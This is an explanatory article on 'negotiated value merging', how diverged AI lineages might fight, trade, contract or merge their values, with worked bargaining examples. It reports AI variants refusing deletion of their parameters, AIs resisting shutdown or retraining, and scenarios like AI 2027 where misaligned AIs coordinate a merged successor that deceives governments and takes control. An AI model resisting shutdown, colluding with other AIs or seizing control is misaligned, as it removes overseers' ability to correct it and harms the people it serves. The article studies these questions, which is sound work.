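# Negotiated value merging between diverged AI lineages

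## How copies of one AI come to differ, and what merging their values would mean

Negotiated value merging, also known as a value handshake, is a proposed way for AI systems with conflicting goals to end the conflict. The systems agree on one compromise set of values to govern everything they control, instead of fighting or negotiating each dispute separately. Writers on AI have discussed the idea since at least 2008. It assumes AIs that can hold resources, pursue their own goals and rebuild themselves or one another, so it remains a thought experiment, though one with a fair amount of theory behind it.

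A lineage here means an AI model together with the copies and successors descended from it, and drift means a change in what a lineage pursues. The usual version of negotiated value merging involves two AIs with separate makers, but two lineages that start from the same model and drift apart may one day face the same choice about whether to merge their values.

### From one model to many

A neural network's parameters are numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to its input. They are stored in a file, and copying the file copies the model exactly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this ease of duplication a fundamental fact about AI systems, one that lets a developer spread the cost of one training run over millions of running instances. Two instances may respond differently because their conversations differ, but they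 are the same model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes a cycle in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and deploy it. Under this cycle, the parameters of most commercial systems do not change until the next update.

So copies diverge when someone changes the parameters of one and leaves the other alone. The commonest way to do that is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used data on 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of such models, to draw family trees. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded derivatives across five generations. (That number overstates the divergence. Of the model's eighteen direct offspring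 only five were fine-tunes, and the rest were compressed versions meant to do the same job more cheaply.)

Some companies specialize a model more thoroughly. According to Lorica's *What I learned from companies training their own models* (2026), Thomson Reuters takes a strong model with public parameters, continues its basic training on the company's own data, and then trains it in several more stages. The company had first tried lighter fine-tuning, which improved the model on the targeted tasks but made it worse at others, since changes to shared parameters usually have effects beyond their target.

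Continued learning would make copies diverge fastest. *Sleep-Time Training* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for retraining a personal assistant overnight on what happened during the day, so two people who started with the same assistant would have different models the next morning. A second model corrects the day's failed attempts, and the system replays the corrected versions to check that they work. The assistant then trains on the corrections, and afterwards on pairs of attempts that show where repairing a single step changed the result. In a simulated four-day test, the gains lasted from one night to the next and carried over to unfamiliar tasks, even when the prompt no longer mentioned the user's preferences.

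The preferences in that test were minor, such as how a user likes things formatted. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives three reasons to think continued learning could also change a model's deeper values. First, developers choose their training data with some care, while a deployed model would learn from whatever its job rewards. Second, a model that reflects on its goals may reorganize them, for instance by treating several old values as special cases of one simpler value, and with lasting memory it would keep the result. Third, values could spread between instances that share memories or updates, which would keep those instances similar to each other while the whole group moved away from related models outside it.

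### Whether training changes what a model pursues

Models with different parameters can still have the same goals. A model with extra training in tax law may only know more tax law. But several experiments from 2026 found that training changed models' preferences as well as their skills.

The clearest demonstration that copies of one model can diverge concerns political opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven versions of one base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. The versions differed only in the share of Democratic answers in their training data, which rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Among the versions' answers that matched one party's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0.00 in one version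 to 0.99 in another. Across the models they trained, opinions also shifted on questions that the training had not covered, though less. The study measured survey answers, which are very different from goals.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) reports differences between variants that are closer to differences in goals. The researchers trained variants of five base models on statements about what a model's "I" refers to: its parameters, the process now running, its model family, its objective or its preferences. The statements described when that thing counts as the same and when it ends, and the researchers filtered out anything that expressed a wish or a value judgment. Each variant still became more protective of the thing it had learned to identify with. When a maintainer proposed to delete the model's parameters, the variants that identified with their parameters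 refused 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. The corresponding increase for the objective was only 8 points.

When asked to set the mix of training data for a successor, the variants also increased the share that taught their own self-description in 67 to 88 percent of responses. This matters for merging because each party would have to accept a successor that is not simply its own continuation. These results come from multiple-choice scenarios and a single training run per variant, so they show stated preferences, and nobody yet knows how well those preferences survive further training or translate into action.

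In both experiments the researchers set out to produce a difference, but drift can also be a side effect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Harmful advice pushed the models toward options that expanded their own resources or role far more than correct advice did, even though such options have nothing to do with medicine. One of the two models reasons before it answers, and its answers looked normal even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With the reasoning switched off, the same model shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

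Ordinary training data changes a model less. *Objective Matters* (2026) found that training a model on school mathematics problems shifted its scores on traits such as narcissism only modestly, mostly within the margin of error, until the training runs grew large. Some training methods limited the drift even in large runs. Copies of one AI can plainly develop different goals, but a developer who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose may well produce a lineage whose goals have hardly changed.

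### Utility functions and a dispute over 100 units

Arguments about merging mostly describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order, because they determine what the agent does under uncertainty. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible results, each multiplied by its probability. An agent that values three outcomes at 10, 6 and 0 will choose the middle outcome for certain over an even chance of the best or the worst, which has an expected utility of 5. If the chance of the best outcome rises to 70 percent, the gamble's expected utility rises to 7 and the agent will take it.

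Nobody writes such a function into a language model, but researchers can fit one by offering the model many pairs of options and finding the numbers that best reproduce its choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), functions fitted this way to seven models predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. The paper is about a gap, though, between these rankings and how the models behave, so a fitted function may summarize what a model chooses when asked without driving its behavior.

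The same technique can compare related models. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fitted utilities over 1,000 tasks to a Llama model and to variants of it trained to have different characters. Other researchers had trained one variant to hide malice inside helpful-looking advice, and its utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of utilities rise and fall together, and 0 would mean no relation, so the two models' preferences were almost unrelated, with a slight tendency to be opposed.

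Now suppose that two lineages, A and B, descend from one ancestor and have drifted until each pursues a project of its own. They dispute 100 units of resources, which could be computing time, energy or anything else that both projects can use. A values a unit spent on its own project at 1 and a unit spent on B's at 0. B's values are the reverse. If they go to war, A wins everything with probability 0.6, and the fighting destroys 20 units whoever wins. Both sides know these figures. The expected value of war is then:

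- for A, 0.6 × 80 = 48
- for B, 0.4 × 80 = 32

These two numbers are the disagreement point, which is what each party expects to get without a deal. Both parties do better than they would by fighting if A gets more than 48 of the 100 units and B gets more than 32, so A's share can lie anywhere between 48 and 68. A split of 60 to 40, for example, leaves A better off by 12 and B by 8. This range is 20 units wide because war would destroy 20 units. If war destroyed nothing, A could expect 60 from it and B 40, and no division would leave both better off.

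An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. If A and B are dividing 100 units, giving A 50 and B 40 is not Pareto optimal, because either could receive the remaining ten at no loss to the other. Every division that uses all 100 units is Pareto optimal, even one that gives them all to A, so the standard rules out waste but doesn't determine how much each party gets.

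### What A and B could do

Broadly, two lineages in this position have five options.

- They can fight.
- They can trade, each keeping its own holdings and exchanging what the other values more. This works only once they agree on who holds what.
- They can divide the disputed resources and leave each other alone. Such a settlement is a partition: each side keeps its own values and gets a share to use as it likes.
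- They can submit to common rules, such as a body of law or an arbitrator, that settle this dispute and later ones.
- They can merge.

In a merger, two or more AIs agree to hand their resources to a successor, or to change themselves, so that one compromise set of values governs them all. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, describes both forms. In the first, the parties build a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their utility functions, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. In the second, each party rewrites itself to maximize that same average, so they don't need a new AI. A party's bargaining weight is the multiplier its utility function receives in the average. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, studies a setup similar to the first form, in which two players with different utility functions, and possibly different beliefs,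 build one machine to act for both. Critch derives a condition that any Pareto optimal policy for the machine must meet.

Unlike the other four options, a merger leaves nobody who holds the old values and has the means to act on them. Under a partition, A still pursues its own project with its 60 units, and could break the deal if its prospects in a war improved. After a merger, a single successor controls all 100 units and cares about both projects.

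"Merging" has two other uses that are easy to confuse with this one. Machine-learning engineers merge models by combining their networks directly, for example by averaging their parameters, without any negotiation between the models. Companies also merge, and Dai starts from that comparison. Two firms that merge avoid the bargaining and contract enforcement that trade requires, but they take on agency costs, the losses that arise because the people who run a company have interests of their own. Those costs last as long as the company does. Dai suggests that merging AIs would avoid them because the successor would have only the agreed goal, and the parties would need to check this only once, while building it.

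There are three competing views on whether A and B would choose this option. The first is that sufficiently capable AIs would merge, because a single compromise successor wastes less than war or endless dealing between rivals. The second is that they would settle peacefully but stay separate, each keeping its own values under some mix of partition, trade and common rules. The third is that they would often fail to settle, or settle too late, because each side has private information and neither can make binding promises. Hammond and colleagues count these two sources of conflict among the main risks when advanced AIs deal with one another.

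## The view that capable AIs would merge

The case for merging starts from Dai's 2008 comparison of AIs with companies. Companies have to keep spending money on a trading relationship or a merger for as long as it lasts, while AIs would spend resources on merging only once.

### The costs of trading and the costs of merging

Dai lists three costs of trade. The first is bargaining, which the parties repeat with every deal. A and B might settle their 100 units and have to bargain again when another 50 turn up. The second is contract enforcement. Someone has to monitor for broken promises and punish them, and monitoring uses resources even when everyone complies. The third is missed opportunities due to asymmetric information, where one side knows something the other doesn't and has a reason to hide it.

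*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) illustrates this last cost with a monopolist. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.) A seller who knew what the product was worth to each buyer could charge each a penny less than that, and every worthwhile sale would happen. Buyers won't reveal the figure, because they would pay more if they did, so the seller sets one price for all. Suppose the product costs 1 to make, and one buyer values it at 10 and another at 4. A price just under 10 earns the seller about 9 from one sale, while a price just under 4 earns about 6 from two. The seller picks the higher price and loses the second sale, which would have created 3 units of value. A and B could lose exchanges in the same way. If A asks a high price for a data center because it suspects that B needs it badly, but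 B needs it only a little, B will turn down a sale that would have benefited both at a lower price.

The agency costs of a merger come from staff, since a company that buys its supplier must supervise the supplier's workers and absorb any losses the supervisors miss. An AI that pursues a single utility function has no staff to supervise. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* similarly contrasts the workers in a firm with the parts of an AI, which need not have goals that differ from those of the whole.

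To illustrate with invented figures, suppose trading costs two companies 3 units a year. A merger would save all of that but add agency costs of 4 units a year, so they should stay separate. If trading also costs two AIs 3 units a year, a merger would save all of that and add only a one-time cost of 10 units to check the successor. The AIs would recover that cost during the fourth year and save 3 units a year afterward.

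Merging therefore depends heavily on the parties being able to verify the machine they build together. Dai thought this would be much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running. An AI already in operation could show its partner one program and run another, whereas parties who build a machine together can watch what goes into it. Dai later called this secure joint construction.

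If the argument holds for two AIs, it also holds for later mergers, since any AIs that remain separate still lose resources to trading. Dai tentatively concluded that "any society of AIs will voluntarily merge into a singleton", meaning a single decision-making agency with no rival able to resist it. Minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves might not form a singleton. They could all adopt one combined utility function, but they might need a trusted third party to confirm that everyone had done so, and there would be no third party once only two blocs were left.

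Dai also noticed a weakness in the argument's assumption that an AI maximizes a utility function. Dai had previously argued against equating intelligence with utility maximization, and some goals, such as finding the answers to philosophical questions, don't fit that description. Dai answered that an AI might satisfy those goals first, after which the remaining ones would fit. But then an AI that is still working out what it values has no definite utility function to average with another AI's, so it has a reason to put off merging.

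### Alexander's value handshake

The best-known version of the idea comes from *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander combines five speculative ideas into a half-joking proof that something very like God exists. One of the five is the value handshake, which makes sense without the theology. In his example, humans build an AI whose goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy build one whose goal is to turn it into thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet between the two galaxies.

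Alexander gives several reasons for the two AIs not to fight. Either one might lose and disappear. Preparing for war uses up resources that could have become paperclips. The war could leave the winner too weak to resist a third party. A losing superintelligence might try to destroy the universe, perhaps by triggering a collapse of the physical vacuum. And if both AIs can predict how the war would go, fighting it would be "redundant and kind of stupid".

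In the dispute between A and B, the risk of losing adds nothing, because the expected values of 48 and 32 already include it. It would matter separately only to a party that disliked risk for its own sake. The waste is the 20 units that war destroys. Scorched-earth tactics would increase it. If the loser could ruin half of what was left, the winner would get only 40 units, and war would be worth 24 to A and 16 to B. Both would then prefer any split that gave A between 24 and 84 units to war, a range of 60 units instead of 20. A predatory third party has a similar effect, because winning is worth less if the winner may soon lose everything.

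If both AIs can predict that A would certainly win a war, A can expect 80 units from fighting and B can expect nothing, so B can get at most 20 from a deal. They still have a reason not to fight, but B gets far less than 40. In Alexander's example, both AIs know that the odds are 60 to 40. The example therefore works only if the AIs can predict the odds of a war but not who would win.

All these reasons favor any kind of peace, and Alexander grants that the AIs could sign an ordinary treaty giving each of them half the universe. But superintelligences that trusted each other would have the more attractive option of merging into one that held the values of both parents "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". He leaves open exactly how to set these weights. If the odds of victory were 60 to 40, both AIs would replace their own programming with that of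 a child they had agreed on beforehand, which would aim for a 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks.

Alexander sees two advantages over the treaty. The merged AI could put every resource to its best use without trading, and it could show a united front to any third party. The second advantage is clearer, because allies under a treaty can desert each other. The first depends on how the treaty divides resources. Suppose half of the 100 units suit only A's project and the other half suit only B's. A treaty that splits each kind of unit evenly leaves both sides with units they can't use until they swap, but one that gives each side the units that suit it does as well as a merger would. The merger saves the work of arranging and policing the swaps, which is Dai's argument again.

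### When merging beats any division

In the original dispute, a merger offers A and B nothing that a division couldn't, because spending 60 units on A's project and 40 on B's produces the same result whether one AI does it or two. A merger can offer more if there is something they both want.

Suppose A and B discover a joint project that yields 0.8 per unit to each of them. Each party's own project yields it 1 per unit, and the other's project yields it 0. If they merge into a successor that spends all 100 units on the joint project, each gets 80. If they instead divide the units and pursue their own projects, their values add up to at most 100, so they can't both get more than 50. Even by bargaining hard, A could get at most 68 from a division and B at most 52, because the other side could choose war instead. Both would therefore do better by merging.

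A successor that maximizes a weighted average of the two utility functions would choose the joint project unless one party's bargaining weight is 0.8 or more. With weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, for example, a unit spent on A's project adds 0.6 to the average, a unit on B's adds 0.4, and a unit on the joint project adds 0.8.

A and B could also split the units 60 to 40 and each promise to spend its share on the joint project. That would give them 80 each as well, but both would be tempted to cheat:

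| How A spends its 60 units and B its 40 | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the joint project | 80 | 80 |
| A on its own project, B on the joint project | 92 | 32 |
| A on the joint project, B on its own project | 48 | 88 |
| Each on its own project | 60 | 40 |

A and B each get more by spending their units on their own project, whatever the other does. If both do this, they end up with 60 and 40 instead of 80 and 80. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The example shows what A and B lose if they stay separate and can't hold each other to a promise. It doesn't prove that they must merge, because an enforceable contract would also solve the problem. A successor avoids the dilemma because it counts the benefit to both parties whichever units it spends.

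The size of the gain depends on the figure of 0.8. If the joint project yielded only 0.5 per unit for each party, each would get 50, the same as from an even split of the units. Nobody knows how often AIs with different goals would find a project as good as the one in the example. Lineages with a common ancestor seem more likely to find one than unrelated AIs, because training that changed some of their goals may have left others in common. If every gain for one lineage were an equal loss for the other, no such project could exist.

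### The claim that AIs will coordinate cheaply

Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) turns the comparison with companies into a general forecast that AIs will likely coordinate far more easily and on a larger scale than humans can now, for example by merging their utility functions. Disagreeing with the economist Robin Hanson, Dai inferred that AIs able to do this would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves.

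Many safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai thought that a corrigible AI could hardly merge with one that was not corrigible or that answered to different people, and so would be at a disadvantage against AIs that were free to combine. This gives the merging view some support even if most AIs cannot or will not merge, because the few that did would outcompete the rest. But the argument assumes that merging brings a large advantage, which is disputed.

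Dai's essay on economies of scale applies similar reasoning to copies of one AI. Copies that share the same values can ask each other for private information and expect honest answers, so a company staffed by them could keep growing long after a human company had become unmanageable. Drift would undermine this, because once A and B want different things, each has a reason to mislead the other. A merger would be one way to restore honest communication between them.

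Rohin Shah, a researcher who was summarizing the essay for a newsletter, doubted that shared values would remove most coordination costs. In Shah's experience, large companies struggled more because their plans were too big and complicated for anyone to follow easily than because people's interests conflicted with the company's. Dai replied that a merged organization could let its divisions run almost as separate companies and coordinate them only where that was worthwhile. Shah came to think that conflicting interests were the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, partly because Hanson had written that minds with matching values can still coordinate badly. Dai also recalled that many intellectuals had once expected, on theoretical grounds, that central planning would outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale for anyone forecasting from theory, including Dai.

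### The deal in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a story about a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. By 2028 each has a superhuman AI with goals that its makers never intended. The two AIs' goals also differ from each other, but the AIs agree to support one another's interests. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a treaty under which a single successor that they design together, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Each country swaps its AI for Consensus-1, and the governments expect it to want both nations to flourish. Instead Consensus-1, which "inherits the distorted values of both parents, and has no rival", carries out a compromise that the two AIs made to avoid fighting each other.

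This is very close to the merger Dai described, except that the parents' values are much less tidy than a pair of utility functions. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, was created by an earlier AI, Agent-4, which had conflicting drives and couldn't decide which of them were its real goals. Agent-4 mostly put the question off, and gave Agent-5 the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. So the American side can merge before Agent-4 has worked out its values, because Agent-5 is committed to looking after Agent-4 whatever it turns out to want.

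The story doesn't describe the bargaining or specify what share of the compromise each AI got. According to a footnote, the Chinese side may have somewhat different goals, and the story leaves out the details because they didn't seem important.

*AI 2027* is more explicit about the engineering. Nobody today could design a successor that reliably carries out a compromise. *AI 2027* expects this to become easy once developers can give a superintelligence exactly the goals in a written specification, because the same method would work for a treaty. The swap would still be tricky, with each side watching the other replace its machines in stages. But neither side would need to trust the other, whereas Alexander's superintelligences had to, because the old AIs wouldn't be around to go back on the deal.

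*AI 2027* is a scenario, not evidence that AIs would merge. Its writers call it their best guess and admit that much of it is guesswork. It also isn't independent support for Alexander's essay, since Alexander helped write both. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds the cooperation between the two AIs implausible because one is much stronger and negotiation would be difficult. The imbalance alone doesn't rule out a deal. If A had a 95 percent chance of winning, war would be worth 76 to A and 4 to B, and avoiding it would still gain them the same 20 units in total. The difficulty of negotiating is the more serious objection, because it could prevent any deal that would benefit both.

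The group behind the story has since published a second one with a different ending. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 and a Chinese AI form something like a corporate merger, a joint organization of hundreds of thousands of instances of both. They don't combine their values, and the partnership holds only because neither can seize power alone. Later they and a third AI divide outer space, with half going to the Chinese AI and a quarter to each of the others. The three jointly build a new Consensus-1 to enforce the division, and each goes on pursuing its own goals. The scenario's main author had tried an ending without Consensus-1, ran into problems, and couldn't tell whether returning to it showed a lack of imagination or "some genuinely interesting feature of reality".

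## The view that AIs would settle and keep their own values

The three AIs in that second scenario make peace without coming to want the same things, and Robin Hanson had argued long before that peace doesn't require shared values. *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) responds to a workshop where most of the experts thought it very important for future robots to have the right values. Hanson compares the question to choosing a country to emigrate to. People want to know whether they could earn a good living there and whether anyone is likely to rob or kill them, rather than how residents answer surveys about their values. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, under a law that both sides accept, then "you shouldn't much care what exactly they want".

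Hanson allows for some weak exceptions, but they don't always favor similarity. Neighbors who share your taste in food are useful because local shops will stock more of it, but neighbors who share your taste in hiking trails will crowd the trails you like. Two lineages that both wanted the same scarce chips for themselves would likewise compete, however similar their values seemed.

Two agents can want the same kind of thing without wanting each other to have it. The blog post *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* concedes to Hanson that merely wanting the same kind of thing is worth little, but argues that wanting each other to have it would in principle be far better than trade. An economy whose main goal was to please you would do more for you than one that only sold you things. A merged successor would offer something like this to both A and B, although it would have to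 divide its efforts between them.

Hanson's argument also has to hold when some parties are much stronger than others. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises the obvious worry that a stronger party will take a weaker one's property whenever the property, minus the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the owner would produce with it. The post's writer had expected law to protect people only while AIs were about as weak as people, but came to partly agree with Hanson.

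### Dai's reply, and what a contract could do instead

Hanson hoped that robots would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves and with people, who could then live off their property. Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* is partly a reply to this. If AIs that can merge need no law among themselves, trying to carry today's institutions into their era would probably be futile.

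How strong this reply is depends on how much better a merger is than a good contract. The joint project makes a convenient test, because A and B get 80 each if both keep to it, yet A gains 12 by cheating and B gains 8. Suppose they sign a contract under which anyone who diverts units to its own project pays the other compensation worth 15:

| How A spends its 60 units and B its 40 | Value to A | Value to B |
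|---|---|---|
| Both on the joint project | 80 | 80 |
| A on its own project, B on the joint project | 77 | 47 |
| A on the joint project, B on its own project | 63 | 73 |
| Each on its own project | 60 | 40 |

Now A does better by sticking to the joint project whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both keep the contract and get 80, which is what the merger would have given them.

The contract does need someone who can see how each side spends its units and can collect the 15. It also needs a means of payment that both sides value, which is harder to find when their goals differ. It covers only what its drafters thought of, so if a better joint project turns up next year, A and B must negotiate again, while a successor would switch to it.

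So the merger still has an advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on the cost of law. Dai's conclusion holds only if law is expensive and merging is cheap. In the earlier illustration, the merger cost 10 units once and saved 3 units a year in trading costs. If a legal system with many users brought the cost of trading down to half a unit a year, the merger would take twenty years to recover its cost.

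### Contracts and mediators among language models

A mediator, another device from game theory, gets the same result. It is a third party to whom players may hand over a decision, and everyone knows its plan in advance. If A and B both hand over their units, the mediator could spend everything on the joint project. If only one does, it could spend that party's units on that party's own project. Handing over is safe under this plan. If B hands over its units, A gets 80 by doing the same and at most 60 by staying out. If B stays out, A still gets what its own project would have given it. The mediator is rather like a successor for a single decision, except that A and B still exist afterward and still want different things.

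Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied both devices in *CoopEval*, with some funding from the Cooperative AI Foundation. They first proved that if a game has a stable outcome, meaning one where no player can gain by changing course alone, and another outcome is better for everyone, a suitable contract or mediator can make the better outcome stable too. The theorem applies to the joint project, where 60 and 40 is stable and 80 and 80 is better for both. The same holds when players meet repeatedly or can see one another's past conduct, provided that further rounds are likely enough. But the worse outcome also stays stable, because players who expect everyone else to reject a contract have no reason to sign it. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether real agents would reach the better outcome.

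The researchers had language models play four games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone loses if all of them cheat. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers told each one to maximize its own points. In the rounds with contracts or mediators, every player drafted a proposal, all of them voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning proposal. The experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

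In the results, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone cheats, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Changing partners, with each partner's record on view | 0.32 | not calculated |
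| The same, plus the records of past partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The newer models nearly always cheated when nothing stopped them, but cooperated once an arrangement made it in their interest. Much of the shortfall in cooperation under mediation came from GPT-4o and the Qwen model, which often failed to hand over their decisions even when doing so would have benefited them. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time.

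This is decent evidence that agents without shared values can write and accept their own contracts. But the software applied the winning contract automatically, so this isn't evidence that anyone could enforce a contract between powerful AIs. Tewolde adds in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the ranking applies only to these versions of each arrangement, and that agents who cooperate well may also collude against outsiders.

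Tewolde also describes a follow-up experiment in which language models generally cooperated more when they were told that their partner resembled them. This could help two lineages with a common ancestor cooperate. But it made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful test or from random numbers, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to others. A and B might therefore trust each other because of their shared origin long after they had drifted too far apart to justify it.

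### Property and contract rights

A contract is of little use to a party that no court recognizes. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting highly capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue over harm done to them, with the aim of keeping peace between AIs and people. At present an AI is its maker's property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. The AI will want to prevent that, so each side does best by disabling the other first.

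Salib and Goldstein argue that ordinary trade could keep the two sides from destroying each other. A contract not to do so wouldn't work, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But courts can enforce a small exchange, such as computing power for medical research, and the prospect of thousands more makes the other side worth more to trade with than to destroy.

Suppose A and B have split their 100 units 60 to 40, and A's chances in a war later improve. Winning would give A 80 units, so A expects more from war than from peace once its chance of victory passes 75 percent. If future trade with B is worth another 10 units to A, the threshold rises to 87.5 percent. Trade therefore makes the settlement more stable, but A will still break it if its chance of victory passes the higher threshold.

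Salib and Goldstein accept that trade no longer prevents conflict if one side can win while losing almost nothing, or if the other has nothing to offer. They think people may have something to offer for a long time, even to AIs that are better at every task. An AI short of chips could gain by paying people to maintain its servers, because that would free its chips for the work it values most. The argument fails if the AI is short of energy, which people also need to live.

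This argument carries over poorly to two AI lineages. Both run on chips and electricity, so they compete for the same scarce resources. Their skills may also be similar, unless their developers specialized them for different work. They could still swap holdings that suit the other side better, but that incentive lasts only until the swaps are complete, as Salib and Goldstein say of trade in resources alone. An AI that could easily coordinate with many copies of itself might also lose its reason to cooperate with anyone else, which is partly why Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to reproduce.

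Guive reaches a similar conclusion in *The case for AI property rights*, arguing that an AI with wages and savings would risk losing them by rebelling, a deterrent that doesn't exist for an AI with no legal standing. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips could work and invest to buy them, though Guive concedes that it might still prefer to own everything.

### An arbiter instead of a successor

Courts can't restrain parties strong enough to overthrow them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the parties get around this by building an enforcer stronger than any of them.

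Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, Deep-2, have gained control of weapons in many countries, but they put their chance of seizing power at only 10 percent. The third AI, Elara-3, serves the United States and would probably win an all-out war. It still accepts 25 percent of space because it wants to avoid the destruction and would rather take a smaller share than risk losing everything. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, twice Agent-4's share, because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government.

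At first, governments enforce the deal crudely, by shutting down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the high-speed cables between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a stronger AI in secret. Meanwhile, factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, the arbiter the three AIs designed. By the end of 2028, it runs on most of the world's AI chips. The scenario's main author compares Consensus-1 to a government, which people submit to so that their neighbors can't steal from them. The author also says the deal could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and that the version in which it holds was easier to model.

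The Consensus-1 of *AI 2027* had blended values of its own, whereas this one exists to enforce a treaty. An arbiter for A and B would protect A's 60 units from B and B's 40 from A. However much both could gain from the joint project, the arbiter would get involved only if they agreed on it and asked the arbiter to enforce the agreement. A successor would move all 100 units to the project without asking anyone.

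Keeping their own values is less convenient for A and B, but it lets them change their minds. If B drifts further, or realizes that it was wrong about what it wanted, it can redirect its 40 units. A successor would keep pursuing the values B had on the day of the merger. As Dai noticed, this matters most to AIs that are still working out their goals.

The difference between an arbiter and a successor shrinks as the treaty gets vaguer. Suppose another 50 units are found and the treaty requires only that new resources be shared fairly. The arbiter must then judge how much each project would gain from them and how to weigh one gain against the other, which are the judgments a combined utility function is meant to capture. In the original dispute, where a merger and a 60-40 division give the same result, there may be no visible difference between an arbiter and a successor.

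An arbiter and a successor start out with similar power. An arbiter that no party can resist is a singleton, and a mistake in its goals would be about as hard to correct as a mistake in a successor's. The AIs in the scenario are not entirely sure that they built their deal into Consensus-1 correctly, and once it controls most of the chips, they can do little except wait to find out.

### Coalitions that act as one agent

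A middle position is that a group can act as one agent while its members keep their own goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo develops this idea in *Coalitional agency* (2024), starting with a single mind. He treats an agent's goals as self-interested subagents that bargain over how the whole agent changes. A simple subagent can keep its influence as others become cleverer if it secured that influence early, much as childhood goals still affect what adults do. Ngo thinks companies and countries can work the same way. The United States began as a coalition of states and has been balancing their rights against the benefits of central power ever since.

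A coalition of A and B might have one budget and one policy toward outsiders, set through a joint procedure. If both agreed, it could fund the joint project as fully as a merged successor would. If the coalition neglected B's project, B would still exist to object, a protection that a merger removes.

The same protection makes a coalition clumsy. Ngo borrows Hanson's idea that organizations rot as the boundaries between their parts break down, and admits that letting every member weigh in on every decision encourages this. Ngo suggests giving members clearly separate responsibilities or reorganizing from time to time, but members may not trust a reorganization that comes from the top.

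It is harder to explain why a member that has become much stronger would keep its old promises when nobody outside the coalition can enforce them. Ngo tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments can hardly expect its future self to keep its current ones, so many agents might settle on a convention of keeping past commitments. Ngo calls the whole theory speculative and leaves open whether such a convention exists. The reasoning also seems better suited to one agent over time than to two lineages, because lineage A could betray lineage B and still stay loyal to its past self.

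Ngo's other reason for hope is that as an agent grows, honoring old bargains takes a smaller share of its resources. If A's holdings grew from 60 units to 6,000, the 40 units it left to B would equal less than 1 percent of what it had. But if A still valued every unit equally, it would gain as much from taking those 40 as before.

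## The view that bargaining would fail or come too late

If A may one day be strong enough to take B's 40 units, B has a reason to attack while it still has a chance. Political scientists have long studied this problem in wars between countries. Some of their explanations assume both sides are perfectly rational, so greater intelligence alone would not protect AIs from it.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys things, so some peaceful settlement should suit both sides better than fighting. The same fact gives A and B their range of possible deals. Showing that each side hoped to gain from a war is therefore not enough to explain it. The explanation also has to show why they missed a deal that would have given both of them more.

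Fearon finds that bargaining can fail for three reasons. The parties may hide information and have reasons to lie about it, they may be unable to make binding promises, or they may be fighting over something that can't be divided.

### Hidden strength

So far both lineages have agreed that A would win a war with probability 0.6. Suppose instead that A puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and B puts its own at 0.5. A then expects 64 units from war and B expects 40. Together they expect 104, so no division of 100 units will satisfy both. This happens whenever the two estimates add up to more than 1.25.

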